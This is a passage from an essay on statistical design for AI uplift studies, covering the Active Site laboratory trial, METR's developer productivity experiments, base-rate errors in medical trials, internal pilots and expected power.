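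What the participants did matters more. The essay *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) argues that this study measured knowledge and reasoning while Active Site's measured physical work, and that AI is removing the intellectual barriers faster than the physical ones. That seems reasonable. Zhang and colleagues could collect 40 answers per person because most questions took at most an hour and a half. Participants can't repeat an eight-week laboratory sequence 40 times, so researchers measuring physical work have to get more information from a single attempt.

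### Recording progress through the laboratory tasks

Active Site preregistered one milestone for each laboratory task as a measure of partial success. The table compares the milestones with full success, counting everyone in the trial.

| Task | Milestone, internet only | Milestone, with AI | Success, internet only | Success, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 64.5% | 75.3% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
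| Molecular cloning | 23.7% | 28.6% | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 13.2% | 13.0% | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| RNA quantification | 9.2% | 18.2% | 6.6% | 10.4% |

The milestones came so late in the tasks that people reached them not much more often than they succeeded. None of the four differences was significant, though the p-value for RNA quantification was 0.084. In virus production, 14 people with AI succeeded but only ten reached the milestone, so at least four succeeded without reaching it. A milestone that people can succeed without reaching measures something different from progress towards success. To replace a rare outcome with a more common one, designers should place the milestone earlier and check in a pilot that people who succeed also reach it.

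Hong and colleagues then divided the four tasks into 22 steps, starting with whether people began the task at all. The AI arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the last step of cloning. The same people attempted all four tasks, and anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones, so one early advantage could show up repeatedly. Treating each step as a separate coin toss would therefore be badly wrong, for the same reason as with Marcus's coin tosses. It would put the probability of leading on at least 21 of 22 steps by chance at about 1 in 180,000.

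A better analysis uses only the furthest step each person reached in each task. Hong and colleagues did this with ordinal regression, which is designed for ordered categories. Their model assumes that AI multiplies the odds of getting past each step in a task by the same factor, which it estimates. The estimated probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96% across the four tasks. Under mild starting assumptions, these figures correspond roughly to one-sided p-values between 0.19 and 0.04. This is some evidence that AI helped people get further, but it isn't conclusive for any one task.

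Recording steps can greatly increase a trial's power. Suppose AI doubles the odds of getting past each step, and participants are spread evenly over six levels of progress. A trial that records those levels needs about 110 people per arm for 90% power. One that records only whether people finish needs about 440 per arm if 6.6% finish without AI.

### Does partial progress predict finishing?

The saving depends on AI helping as much with the last step as with the first. AI could easily help people get started, by explaining the task and suggesting materials, without making them any better at the difficult work that follows. The *Principles and Guidelines* warn about the general problem of outcomes that are easy to score but are poor measures of the ability that matters.

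The cloning results fit this objection. In the AI arm, 22 people reached the milestone, compared with 18 in the control arm, but only 12 of the 22 went on to succeed, compared with 14 of the 18. AI may have helped less capable people reach the milestone, or the models may have given bad advice on the remaining steps. The numbers are small enough that chance could also explain the difference.

Hong and colleagues reply that progress could still matter, because someone who reaches a late step may be more likely to finish eventually than someone who fails early. Their trial stopped after eight weeks, when some people may have been close to finishing. The cell culture results give this argument some support. People in the AI arm succeeded about six days earlier on average and took a median of three attempts instead of four, and more of them had succeeded by the end. Faster early progress would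 also leave more time for virus production.

The strength of this reply depends on whether the extra people who make progress can also finish. If AI raises the share reaching the final step from 40% to 60%, and one in five people at that step can finish, the success rate rises from 8% to 12%. If none of the extra people can finish, it stays at 8%. A trial in which only nine people finish the whole sequence can't distinguish these possibilities. Step-level results are therefore good evidence about where AI helps, but much weaker evidence about how many more people would complete the sequence.

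### Pooling the tasks

Hong and colleagues also combined successes and failures from all five tasks, including the micropipetting warm-up, in one statistical model. The model uses partial pooling, which estimates AI's effect on each task and pulls that estimate towards the average of all the tasks, with a stronger pull where there is less data. The estimate for cloning, which had 26 successes, therefore depends more on the other tasks than the estimate for cell culture, which had 95. Partial pooling gives less noisy estimates for tasks with few successes than analysing each task separately, and it avoids hiding real differences by assuming that AI has the same effect on every task. The model also estimates each participant's general skill, because the same people tend to succeed at several tasks.

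For the core sequence, the model gives a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model and its starting assumptions are right. The estimated probability that AI helped is 78%. For a new task of the same general kind, the ratio is 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This second ratio concerns full success at a typical task, although *From Protocol to Pipette* describes it as an improvement in step-by-step progress.

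The model shows a probable benefit from AI, even though slightly fewer people in the AI arm finished the core sequence, because it uses the separate task results as well as the nine people who finished. The observed risk ratios for cell culture, cloning and virus production were 1.25, 0.85 and 1.54, which multiply to about 1.6. If success at the three tasks were independent, we would therefore expect more finishers with AI. The model gives a lower figure than 1.6 because it also adjusts for participants' skill and the noise in each estimate.

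Pooling made the estimate much more precise. The upper end of the confidence interval was 11 times the lower end for the primary outcome, but only 3.4 times for the pooled estimate. A trial using only the primary outcome would have needed nearly four times as many people to reach similar precision. But the pooled interval still includes both no effect and the planned risk ratio of 2.15. Its precision also depends on assuming that effects on different tasks are related. If AI is good at explaining cell culture but bad at choosing materials for cloning, results on the first task are a poor guide to the second.

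### Analyses chosen after a null result

Hong and colleagues label the pooled analysis post hoc, meaning that they chose it after seeing the results. Researchers who get a non-significant result can keep trying other analyses until one is significant. With five independent analyses and no real effect, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 23%. Readers can't correct for this unless they know how many analyses the researchers tried.

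Several things make the problem less serious here. Hong and colleagues ran the new analysis because there were few successes, which would have made pooling sensible whichever arm was ahead. They compared four versions of the model, which gave broadly similar pooled estimates but differed on individual tasks. They chose between the versions by how well each predicted results left out of the fitting, not by which showed the largest benefit. Their conclusion is also modest, since a 78% probability of some benefit leaves a 22% probability of none.

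The analysis still deserves less weight than a planned one, because readers can't rule out that the team chose the pooled model and the 22 steps for the results they gave. The team could have prevented this doubt by including both in the analysis plan it wrote while still blind to the arms. A repeat of the trial could register both in advance and keep completion of the whole sequence as a separate outcome.

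## METR's trials with software developers

A laboratory trial gets one attempt at an eight-week sequence from each participant, but a software developer finishes several tasks a week, which let METR get an informative result from only 16 people. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked experienced programmers to list real tasks they wanted to do on open-source projects. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task, so the control arm consisted of tasks rather than people.

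### The 2025 trial

The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When they could use AI, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, which comes to about $74,000 for roughly 490 hours of work, plus a little for training and interviews. The whole Active Site trial cost $1.9 million.

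Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Before the coin flips, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The average forecast was a 39% cut among 34 economists and a 38% cut among 54 machine learning experts. Forecasters of the laboratory trial had also expected too much of AI, but here the forecasts were wrong about the direction of the effect. A one-sided test of whether AI helps could not have shown a slowdown.

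The paper includes no power calculation. The recruitment documents describe a pilot study in which each developer would work at least 20 hours, with funding for around 40. Fifty-one developers filled in an interest form, and about 20 of them had enough experience on their project and were available. The supply of suitable developers and the hours METR would pay for seem to have determined the sample size.

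### Why METR randomised tasks

How long a task takes depends on the developer's speed, the length of the task, whether AI helps, and luck. If researchers randomise developers, one group may happen to be faster, which adds noise to the comparison. They can avoid this by randomising each developer's tasks instead, then comparing the tasks done with AI to those the same developer did without it. The developer's speed affects both average times equally, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

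That leaves differences in the length of the tasks. Before each coin flip, Becker and colleagues asked developers to estimate how long the task would take without AI, and they adjusted for this estimate in the analysis. The outcome of the flip could not have influenced the estimate, so the adjustment removes noise without adding bias.

An invented example shows how much this helps. Sixteen developers do 16 tasks each. The developers' average times have a standard deviation of 30 minutes, and the times for a single developer's tasks have a standard deviation of 60 minutes. AI saves every developer the same amount of time.

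- If eight developers use AI for everything and eight never use it, the variance of one developer's average is 30² + 60² ÷ 16 = 1,125. The average of eight developers has a variance of 1,125 ÷ 8 = 141, and the difference between two such groups has twice that, 281. The standard error is the square root, 16.8 minutes.
- If each developer does eight tasks with AI and eight without, the difference between the two averages has a variance of 60² ÷ 8 + 60² ÷ 8 = 900. Averaging over 16 developers reduces this to 56, and the standard error is 7.5 minutes.
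- If the advance estimates have a correlation of 0.6 with actual times, they account for 0.6² = 36% of the remaining variance. The standard error falls to 7.5 × √0.64 = 6.0 minutes.

| Design | Standard error | Saving it can detect with 90% power (two-sided 5% test) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise developers | 16.8 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Randomise tasks | 7.5 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Randomise tasks and adjust for estimates | 6.0 minutes | 19 minutes |

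A trial that randomised developers instead of tasks would need 80 developers to match the 7.5 minutes achieved by randomising the tasks of 16 developers. Adding more tasks per developer would help such a trial little, for the same reason that the design effect limits the value of many answers from one person.

In the actual trial, Becker and colleagues first tried to balance the conditions within blocks of similar tasks, but the developers' lists were too short, so after 25 tasks they switched to a coin flip for each task. One developer ended up with nine tasks with AI and only two without. When the split is this uneven, differences in skill between developers don't fully cancel out. But faster developers also give shorter estimates, so adjusting for the estimates removes most of the difference in speed. Becker and colleagues found that also adjusting for which developer did each task explained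 very little additional variation.

Although the developers were wrong about the direction of AI's effect, they could judge quite well which tasks would take longer. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with actual times for tasks done without AI. This mattered for the result because the tasks randomly assigned to the AI condition happened to be slightly longer (an average estimate of 116 minutes, against 106). The raw averages show a slowdown of 34%, and Becker and colleagues attribute the difference between that and 19% to this imbalance.

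### The spread of completion times

As in trials that compare average scores, designers have to assume a spread instead of a base rate, here the spread of completion times. Becker and colleagues analysed the logarithm of each time, so effects can be expressed as percentages. Their confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.079 on that scale. With 136 tasks in one group and 110 in the other, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.62 after adjusting for each task's estimated length. If the variation follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, about a third of the tasks took either less than 54% or more than 185% of the typical time for their estimated length.

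With that spread, 246 tasks gave the trial about 93% power to detect the 24% saving that the developers forecast, using a two-sided 5% test, but only 27% power to detect a 10% saving. If the standard deviation had been 50% larger, power for the 24% saving would have been 64%. A wrong guess about the spread can therefore leave a trial underpowered, but a small pilot can check the guess. Two typical developers could complete thirty tasks between them, enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 25%.

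A wrong guess about the effect would have done more damage. A trial needs only about 70 tasks to have 90% power to detect the 38% saving that the machine learning experts expected. If METR had stopped there and found the same 19% slowdown, the confidence interval would have run from 11% shorter to 59% longer, and the study's most surprising finding would have been inconclusive.

### How far sixteen people can stand for others

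The main confidence interval treats the tasks as the sample and the developers as fixed. It shows how precisely the trial measured AI's effect on these 16 people's work. Applying the result to other developers also requires knowing how much AI's effect varies from person to person.

Suppose the time AI saves in the invented example varies between developers with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. For conclusions about developers in general, this adds 20² ÷ 16 = 25 to the variance of 36, and the standard error rises from 6.0 to 7.8 minutes. More tasks per developer would shrink the 36 but not the 25, so the standard error could not fall below five minutes unless the trial included more developers.

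Becker and colleagues resampled developers as well as tasks and got a "somewhat wider" interval. They estimate that AI slowed 75% of the developers, so the average slowdown did not depend on one or two extreme cases. But five developers supplied 112 of the 246 tasks, and resampling cannot show how AI would have affected kinds of developers who were not in the study.

The estimated speedup of about 25% for developers with more than 50 hours of experience in Cursor came from one person's tasks. After publication, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and belonged in that group too. Including his tasks moves the estimate to about zero.

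METR (2025) later wrote that the gap between what developers expected and what happened is stronger evidence than the slowdown, and more likely to hold elsewhere. This seems right, because the confidence interval for the slowdown comes close to zero, but even its lower end is far from the 24% saving developers expected.

### Why a laboratory trial cannot easily do the same

The design of the developer trials works because taking AI away returns a person to roughly where they were before. This was not perfectly true even in programming. One developer said the AI had found a helper function in his own project that he didn't know existed, and he could presumably use it afterwards on tasks without AI. Such effects make the AI and no-AI conditions more alike, but they are probably small for people who already know a project well.

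Beginners in a laboratory benefit from AI mostly by learning from it, and someone who has learned from a model how to keep cells alive still knows how after losing access to the model. Suppose 40% of beginners succeed at a task without AI and 60% succeed with it, and everyone switches condition halfway through the trial. In the first half, the difference is 20 percentage points. In the second half, there is no difference, because the people who lost the AI keep what they learned and succeed 60% of the time, as do the people who gained it. The average difference over both halves is 10 points, and detecting it would take about four times as many people as detecting a difference of 20.

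Having everyone work without AI first avoids this problem, but then researchers can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of practice. A second eight-week sequence would also double the time each person spends in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues could alternate conditions because their participants answered many separate questions, and the answer to one seldom helps much with the next. Laboratory researchers can still copy METR's other method and adjust for something measured beforehand, such as scores on a test of reasoning or manual skill. The gain would probably be modest, since no such test is likely to predict success as well as a developer's estimate predicts how long a familiar job will take.

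### The follow-up and the developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools, including agents that carry out whole tasks by themselves. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method broke down. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

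| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, all 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, 10 returning | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, 47 new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither new estimate differs significantly from zero, but the returning developers' result does differ from the first trial's. If the two estimates are independent, the time ratio fell by 31%, with an interval of roughly 5% to 50%. This is some evidence that AI had become more useful to such developers. However, it compares ten people with the original 16, and those who chose to return may have been the ones AI suited best or least.

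The more serious problem was which developers took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One explained that he avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. Others ran several agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken. METR (2026) thinks the main cause was that developers expected more from AI, and that the lower pay also contributed.

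Adding more tasks does not correct the bias that arises when developers choose which tasks to submit. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 50% on the other half, and all the tasks would take equally long without it. The true average saving is 30%. If the developer submits only the tasks where AI helps little, the trial will measure a saving of 10%, and a larger sample will only narrow the interval around that wrong figure.

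*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, tried to estimate how large the distortion might be. It found a time saving of 6% over the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and about 25% for the developer whom AI helped most. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing half resembled the most favourable cases in the data, which gave a saving of 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour a high figure, and the data cannot show whether the missing tasks were like that.

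METR concluded that the experiment gives "an unreliable signal" of AI's current effect. It believes AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, and that its estimates are probably too low, but calls the data only very weak evidence on the size of the change. It listed ways forward, including shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, questionnaires, and randomising developers instead of tasks. With the last option, each developer either always or never uses AI, so nobody has a reason to hold back particular tasks. But even more people would refuse to join, and METR notes that the design has less power. The standard error in the invented example would more than double.

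### Measuring without a group that has no AI

Since then, METR has mostly avoided asking anyone to work without AI in its publications on the subject. METR (2026) estimated from the transcripts of seven of its own staff that AI sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13, and treated this as a soft upper bound on the real benefit. People use AI where it helps most, so the speedup on those tasks is weak evidence about the rest of their work.

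In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the 2025 trial had misjudged AI's effect on their work. The survey had a far larger sample than either trial, but a larger sample doesn't correct an error that most respondents share.

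METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on company data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding as progress at about twice the previous pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR got from the data to the estimate.

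METR returned to randomisation in November. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR gave everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This design let everyone use AI and kept them from choosing a convenient task. However, each person worked with only one model, so differences in skill between people did not cancel out, and the pilot covered only one task. The result measures the improvement from one model to another. It does not show how much either model adds to what people can do alone, which is the question in most trials about misuse.

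### When a control arm goes out of date

Those trials still need a group without AI, and the developer studies suggest that who is willing to join such a group, and how able they are, may change within a year. Becker and colleagues mention that developers' unaided skills may decline as they rely on AI, which would make AI look better even if the models had not improved. METR's survey report adds that trials may become more expensive as working without AI takes more effort.

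The control arm's tools change too. In the 2025 trial, developers working without AI could still use search engines, some of which already used AI in the background. Unless researchers block such features, an "internet only" condition will differ from year to year.

The confidence interval around Active Site's base rate of 6.6% accounts for chance but not for changes in participants' habits or knowledge. The rate could fall if people are less used to working things out by themselves, or rise if beginners have learned some biology from AI before the trial. If it fell by half, a trial designed to detect a doubling would need about 740 people per arm instead of 350. Refusal to work without AI may be less of a problem with beginners, who have no established way of working to give up. Attendance was about equal in the two arms of the Active Site trial, so it showed no sign of such refusal.

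A team that repeats the trial should therefore recruit a new control arm and check the success rate early. Reusing the 2025 control arm would halve the number of people to recruit, but any change since then in beginners or the internet would look like an effect of the AI.

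## What medical trials have learned about wrong base rates

Medical researchers have planned trials around guessed base rates for decades. They are expected to publish the guess along with the result, so reviewers can compare the two across hundreds of trials, which nobody can yet do for uplift studies. In medicine, the base rate is usually the share of the control group who die or have another event, such as a heart attack. A lower rate than expected is good for patients, but it can reduce the trial's power, just as too few successes can in an uplift study.

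### How wrong the guesses are

*Reporting of sample size calculation in randomised controlled trials*, by Charles, Giraudeau and colleagues, reviewed 215 trials that six leading medical journals published in 2005 and 2006. For 145 of these trials, the reviewers could compare the researchers' assumptions about the control group with the actual results. The assumption was off by more than 30% in 45 trials (31%) and by more than 50% in 24 (17%). Overestimates and underestimates were about equally common, and larger trials did no better than smaller ones.

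Some of these errors are due to chance. The median trial had 425 patients, or about 212 in the control group. If the true event rate was 20% and the researchers had assumed exactly that, the observed rate would still differ from their assumption by more than 9% in relative terms about half the time. But chance explains few errors of 30% and almost none of 50% in a trial of this size.

Other reviews found more overestimates than underestimates. In *Sample size calculations in pediatric clinical trials conducted in an ICU*, Nikolakopoulos, Roes and colleagues (2014) reviewed drug trials in children's intensive care. In the 22 trials with a pass-or-fail outcome that they could check, the trial researchers had overestimated the control group's event rate by a median of 6.9%. The middle half of the errors ran from 12.1% too low to 57.8% too high. *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group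 outcome in randomised trials* reports preliminary results for 45 childhood cancer trials. The control group did better than expected in 33 of them and worse in 11.

The largest and most recent of these reviews, *Accuracy of Event Rate and Effect Size Estimation in Major Cardiovascular Trials* (Olivier, Struß and colleagues, 2024), compared assumed and observed event rates in 321 trials. The median assumed rate was 11.0% and the median observed rate was 9.0%, and 61% of the trials had overestimated the rate. Researchers made larger errors about the treatment's effect, which they overestimated in 82% of the 263 trials that tested whether a treatment was better. The median planned risk reduction was about 28%, but the median observed reduction was about 9%. By the standard formula, lowering the base rate from 11% to 9% raises the required sample by about a quarter, while lowering the risk reduction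 from 28% to 9% raises it more than tenfold. Active Site's laboratory trial seems to have had the same problem, since its assumption about AI's effect probably reduced its power more than its assumed base rate did.

Active Site assumed a base rate of 18.8% and observed 6.6%. Charles and colleagues measured errors relative to the assumed rate. By that measure, Active Site's error was 65%, which would put it among the worst sixth of the trials in their sample. Nikolakopoulos and colleagues divided by the observed rate instead, which makes it an overestimate of about 185%, close to the largest they found. Medical researchers have made errors this large even with far more earlier data.

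Earlier data helped less than one might expect. Olivier and colleagues found that assumed event rates with a stated justification were no more accurate than those without one, and Nikolakopoulos and colleagues found no link between where a figure came from and how wrong it was. Olivier and colleagues suggest that older studies give rates that are too high because medical care keeps improving and trials often exclude the sickest patients, but neither reason applies to beginners in a laboratory.

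A third possible reason, which does apply to uplift studies, is that a high assumed rate can make an affordable trial look large enough. The epidemiologists Schulz and Grimes coined the term "sample size samba" for adjusting the assumptions until the formula gives the number of participants available. Charles and colleagues quote the statistician Stephen Senn, who called the calculation "an excuse for a sample size, not a reason", but they could not tell from published reports how often researchers adjust their assumptions this way.

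### What such errors do to power

Tavernier and Giraudeau (2015), in *Sample Size Calculation*, estimated how much these errors reduce power. They planned one hypothetical trial for each of three kinds of outcome, with 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level. For each trial, they drew 10,000 errors from a distribution fitted to the trials that Charles and colleagues reviewed, and recalculated the power each time.

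| Kind of outcome | What the designer has to guess | Trials with power below 60% | Trials with power above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measurement, such as cholesterol | Standard deviation | 23% | 41% |
| Pass or fail | Success rate in the control group | 0% | 16% |
| Time until an event | Survival rate in the control group | 18% | 6% |

A diet trial's designers assumed that cholesterol levels would have a standard deviation of 0.52 units and planned for 60 people per group. The actual standard deviation was 0.78, which left the trial with 45% power instead of 80%. It would have needed 142 people per group to reach 80%.

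No pass-or-fail trial had power below 60%, but this is less reassuring for uplift studies than it sounds. Tavernier and Giraudeau presume that a success rate is easier to guess than a standard deviation because it is more concrete. Their method also limited how much power a wrong guess could remove. They kept the difference between the arms fixed in percentage points, so a wrong base rate could change only the noise. The noise in a pass-or-fail result is greatest at a 50% success rate, whereas a standard deviation has no upper limit.

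In the invented trial, with planned success rates of 20% and 40%, the effect of a wrong base rate depends on whether the difference or the risk ratio stays fixed. With Tavernier and Giraudeau's two-sided test and 80% power, the trial needs 82 people per arm. If the 20-point difference holds, power can't fall below 73%, whatever the true base rate. If the risk ratio of 2 holds instead, power drops below 60% once the base rate is under about 14%. With errors drawn from Tavernier and Giraudeau's distribution, power would fall below 60% in about 23% of trials, the same share as for measurements.

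Nikolakopoulos and colleagues prefer the risk ratio because they see no reason to expect the same 20-point benefit whether the control rate is 50% or 30%. In their example, a designer assumes that 50% of infants will survive without disability and wants to detect a risk ratio of 1.3, which requires 167 infants per group. If the true rate is 35%, the trial needs 339 per group, and with 167 it has only about 50% power. They estimate that wrong assumptions reduced average power from 83% to 74% across the trials they reviewed.

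Overestimating the base rate is more dangerous when the rate is close to zero, as it often is in misuse trials. If a designer assumes a base rate of 50% and the true rate is 45%, the difference between the arms is a tenth smaller than planned, assuming the risk ratio stays the same. If the designer assumes 10% and the true rate is 5%, the same five-point error halves the difference.

Tavernier and Giraudeau probably did not simulate rates that low. A trial planned to detect a rise from 5% to 15% needs 141 people per arm. If the errors in its assumed base rate followed their distribution and the 10-point difference stayed fixed, about 3% of such trials would have less than 60% power, because a base rate higher than assumed makes the results noisier. None of their pass-or-fail trials fell below 60%, so their assumed rate was presumably well above 5%. Their errors may also be too small for uplift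 trials, whose designers have far fewer earlier trials to learn from. Under their distribution, only about one trial in 17 would overestimate the base rate as badly as Active Site did.

They advise planning for 90% power instead of 80%, which reduced the share of measurement trials with less than 60% power from 23% to 12.7%. Active Site planned for 90%, but its error was much too large for that to offset.

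### Correcting the sample size while the trial runs

Researchers can also wait to set the final sample size until they have seen some results. In an internal pilot, the first participants in the main trial also serve as the pilot. If the researchers look only at the combined results of the two arms, statisticians call the procedure blinded sample-size re-estimation.

1. Before the trial, the researchers choose the effect they want to detect, a provisional sample size, the point at which they will check it, and the most people they can afford.
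2. At that point, someone counts the successes in both arms together, without finding out who had the AI. Suppose 6% of participants have succeeded.
3. The researchers split this combined rate according to the planned effect. If the planned risk ratio is 2 and the arms are equal in size, the success rates must be 4% and 8%, because these average 6% and the second is twice the first.
4. They put the new rates into the standard formula. For 90% power with a one-sided 5% test, it gives about 600 people per arm.
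5. They recruit up to the new number, if they can afford it, and analyse everyone together at the end, including the people who took part before the check.

Keeping the arms combined protects the trial from false positives, because researchers can tell almost nothing about the gap between the arms from the combined rate. If they could see the gap, they might extend the trial whenever it looked promising and stop when it did not, which would give chance differences more opportunities to reach significance.

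For the same reason, the split in the third step can be wrong. If AI makes no difference, the true rate in both arms is 6%, and detecting a doubling from 6% would take about 390 people per arm, not 600. The team would recruit more people than it needed, but would get a more precise estimate of an effect close to zero.

Tavernier and Giraudeau point out that the first participants in a trial should resemble the later ones more closely than people in a separate pilot do. They also list three limits: outcomes have to arrive while recruitment is still open, the researchers need money for a larger trial, and the re-estimated rate can itself be very imprecise.

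If the true rates in the invented trial are 5% and 10%, it needs 474 people per arm. Suppose the team checks after 88 people, half of the planned total. About five times in six, it will have seen between four and ten successes. Four would lead to a new sample size of about 810 per arm, and ten to about 300. The range is wide, but even its lower end is more than three times the planned 88 per arm. The team would therefore have learned from a rough check halfway through that its planned sample was too small, although not exactly how many people it needed.

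### One trial that grew and one that shrank

*Drotrecogin Alfa (Activated) in Adults with Septic Shock* (Ranieri, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) tested a drug for patients whose blood pressure had collapsed because of an infection. The researchers assumed that 35% of patients on placebo would die within 28 days and planned to enroll 1,500 patients, enough to detect a drop of seven percentage points, or a fifth of the assumed rate. They also planned to enlarge the trial if fewer than 30% of the first 750 patients died. The death rate across both groups was 27.6%, so they raised the target to 1,696.

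If the drug cut deaths by a fifth, a combined death rate of 27.6% would mean about 30.7% with placebo and 24.5% with the drug. By the standard formula, 1,500 patients would have given about 76% power to detect this difference, and 1,696 gave about 81%. The death rate then fell further, and 24.2% of patients on placebo died, compared with 26.4% of those on the drug, a risk ratio of 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.28). Although the base rate was wrong twice, the interval excludes the hoped-for 0.80 because 425 patients had died. Active Site had nine successes to compare.

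Another septic shock trial, described in Veeva's registry entry *protocolized care for early septic shock*, compared three ways of treating patients in the first hours. Its overall death rate was also markedly lower than projected, but its investigators responded by cutting the planned number of patients from 1,950 to 1,350.

Both decisions follow from the formula. The investigators in the three-way comparison wanted to detect an absolute reduction of six to seven percentage points, and a fixed difference is easier to detect when events are rarer. Ranieri and colleagues' increase in sample size makes sense only if they expected the drug to prevent a fixed share of deaths. A team that plans to re-estimate its sample size therefore has to choose between a difference and a ratio in advance, because that choice can determine whether the same event count means recruiting more people or fewer.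 Under the *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference*, researchers who report both should state which one they based the sample size on.

### Which uplift trials could do this

Active Site's laboratory trial could not have used an internal pilot. The team randomised everyone in one batch, so nobody was left to recruit by the time there were results. The results also came late because virus production had to wait for cell culture, so a count halfway through would have found few or no people who had completed the sequence, whatever the final rate.

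By the end, nine of the 153 people (5.9%) had succeeded. If the risk ratio were 2.15, as planned, that combined rate would mean success rates of about 3.7% and 8.0% in the two arms, and a trial would need about 510 people per arm. Few teams could find more than a thousand beginners for eight weeks of laboratory work.

A laboratory team could still use the method by running the trial in several rounds. It might train and test 50 people, count the successes in all arms combined, and then decide how many more rounds to pay for. Each round would need its own randomised control arm, so that differences between rounds aren't mistaken for an effect of AI. But if each round takes eight weeks, newer models will probably come out before the last round, and the team will have to keep using old models or accept a result that averages over several.

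Internal pilots suit studies in which people join over several weeks and finish within hours or days, such as OpenAI's trial of written research tasks or Gupta and colleagues' study of attack plans. Researchers who score answers on a scale can re-estimate the standard deviation from the combined scores in the same way. METR could have checked the spread of its developers' completion times after a few dozen tasks and adjusted how many more to assign. In all these studies, someone has to grade the early work promptly, which may be hard if expert graders are scarce.

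A team should also decide beforehand what it will do if the new sample size is more than it can afford. It might stop and save the money, or carry on and say that it can only estimate the effect roughly. It could also switch to a more common outcome, provided it is still blind to the arms.

### Averaging power over the possible base rates

A team that can't adjust the trial once it has started can at least state its uncertainty in the plan by reporting expected power, the weighted average of power over plausible base rates that Holzhauer and Weber suggest.

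Suppose a designer thinks base rates of 5%, 10% and 20% are equally likely and expects AI to double the rate, whichever it is. The table gives the power of three trials using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

| People per arm | Power at 5% | Power at 10% | Power at 20% | Expected power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 35% | 59% | 90% | 61% |
| 180 | 56% | 85% | 99% | 80% |
| 290 | 74% | 96% | over 99% | 90% |

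The trial with 88 people per arm has 90% power only if the most favourable guess is right. Planning for the average base rate, about 12%, gives 180 people per arm, but expected power is then still below 90%. Power is already high at the average base rate, so a higher rate can raise it only slightly, while a lower rate can reduce it a lot. Raising expected power to 90% takes about 290 people per arm, more than three times the original number.

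The result depends on the probabilities the designer chooses. If designers of uplift trials made errors no larger than those in Tavernier and Giraudeau's distribution, the expected power of the 88-per-arm trial would be about 85%. The 61% figure comes from assuming that the base rate could easily be half or a quarter of the best guess. In Active Site's trial, the base rate was about a third of the best guess.

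Some researchers use "assurance" as another name for expected power, but Holzhauer and Weber distinguish the two. Assurance also averages over the designer's uncertainty about the effect, so it is closer to the chance that the trial will succeed. Suppose the designer thinks AI is equally likely to double the success rate or to multiply it by only 1.32, the estimate from Active Site's pooled analysis. The 88-per-arm trial then has an assurance of about 40%.

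Holzhauer and Weber see a use for both the assurance and expected power. A company deciding whether a drug trial is worth its cost needs the assurance. Expected power is more useful to researchers who mainly want to detect effects large enough to matter and don't mind low power for smaller ones. A safety team that would act only if AI at least doubled success should therefore calculate expected power for a doubling, and it should not change the figure because it believes the true effect is probably smaller.

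### Are underpowered trials worth running?

If a realistic calculation gives 61% and the team can't recruit more people, it has to decide whether to run the trial. Medical researchers have argued about this for more than twenty years. In 2002, Halpern, Karlawish and Berlin argued that underpowered trials are usually unethical. Patients accept risks and inconvenience because they believe they are helping to answer a medical question, so it is wrong to enroll them in a trial that is unlikely to answer it. They allowed exceptions for rare diseases, if researchers plan from the start to combine their results with those of similar trials, and for early studies that do not set out to compare treatments.

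Schulz and Grimes replied in 2005 that bias is worse than imprecision. A small trial with sound randomisation gives an unbiased estimate, and researchers can later combine its results with those of other trials in a meta-analysis. They thought such a trial was acceptable if the researchers took care to avoid bias, reported the uncertainty plainly and published whatever they found. They feared that if ethics boards banned all trials below 80% power, many questions would never be studied in randomised trials.

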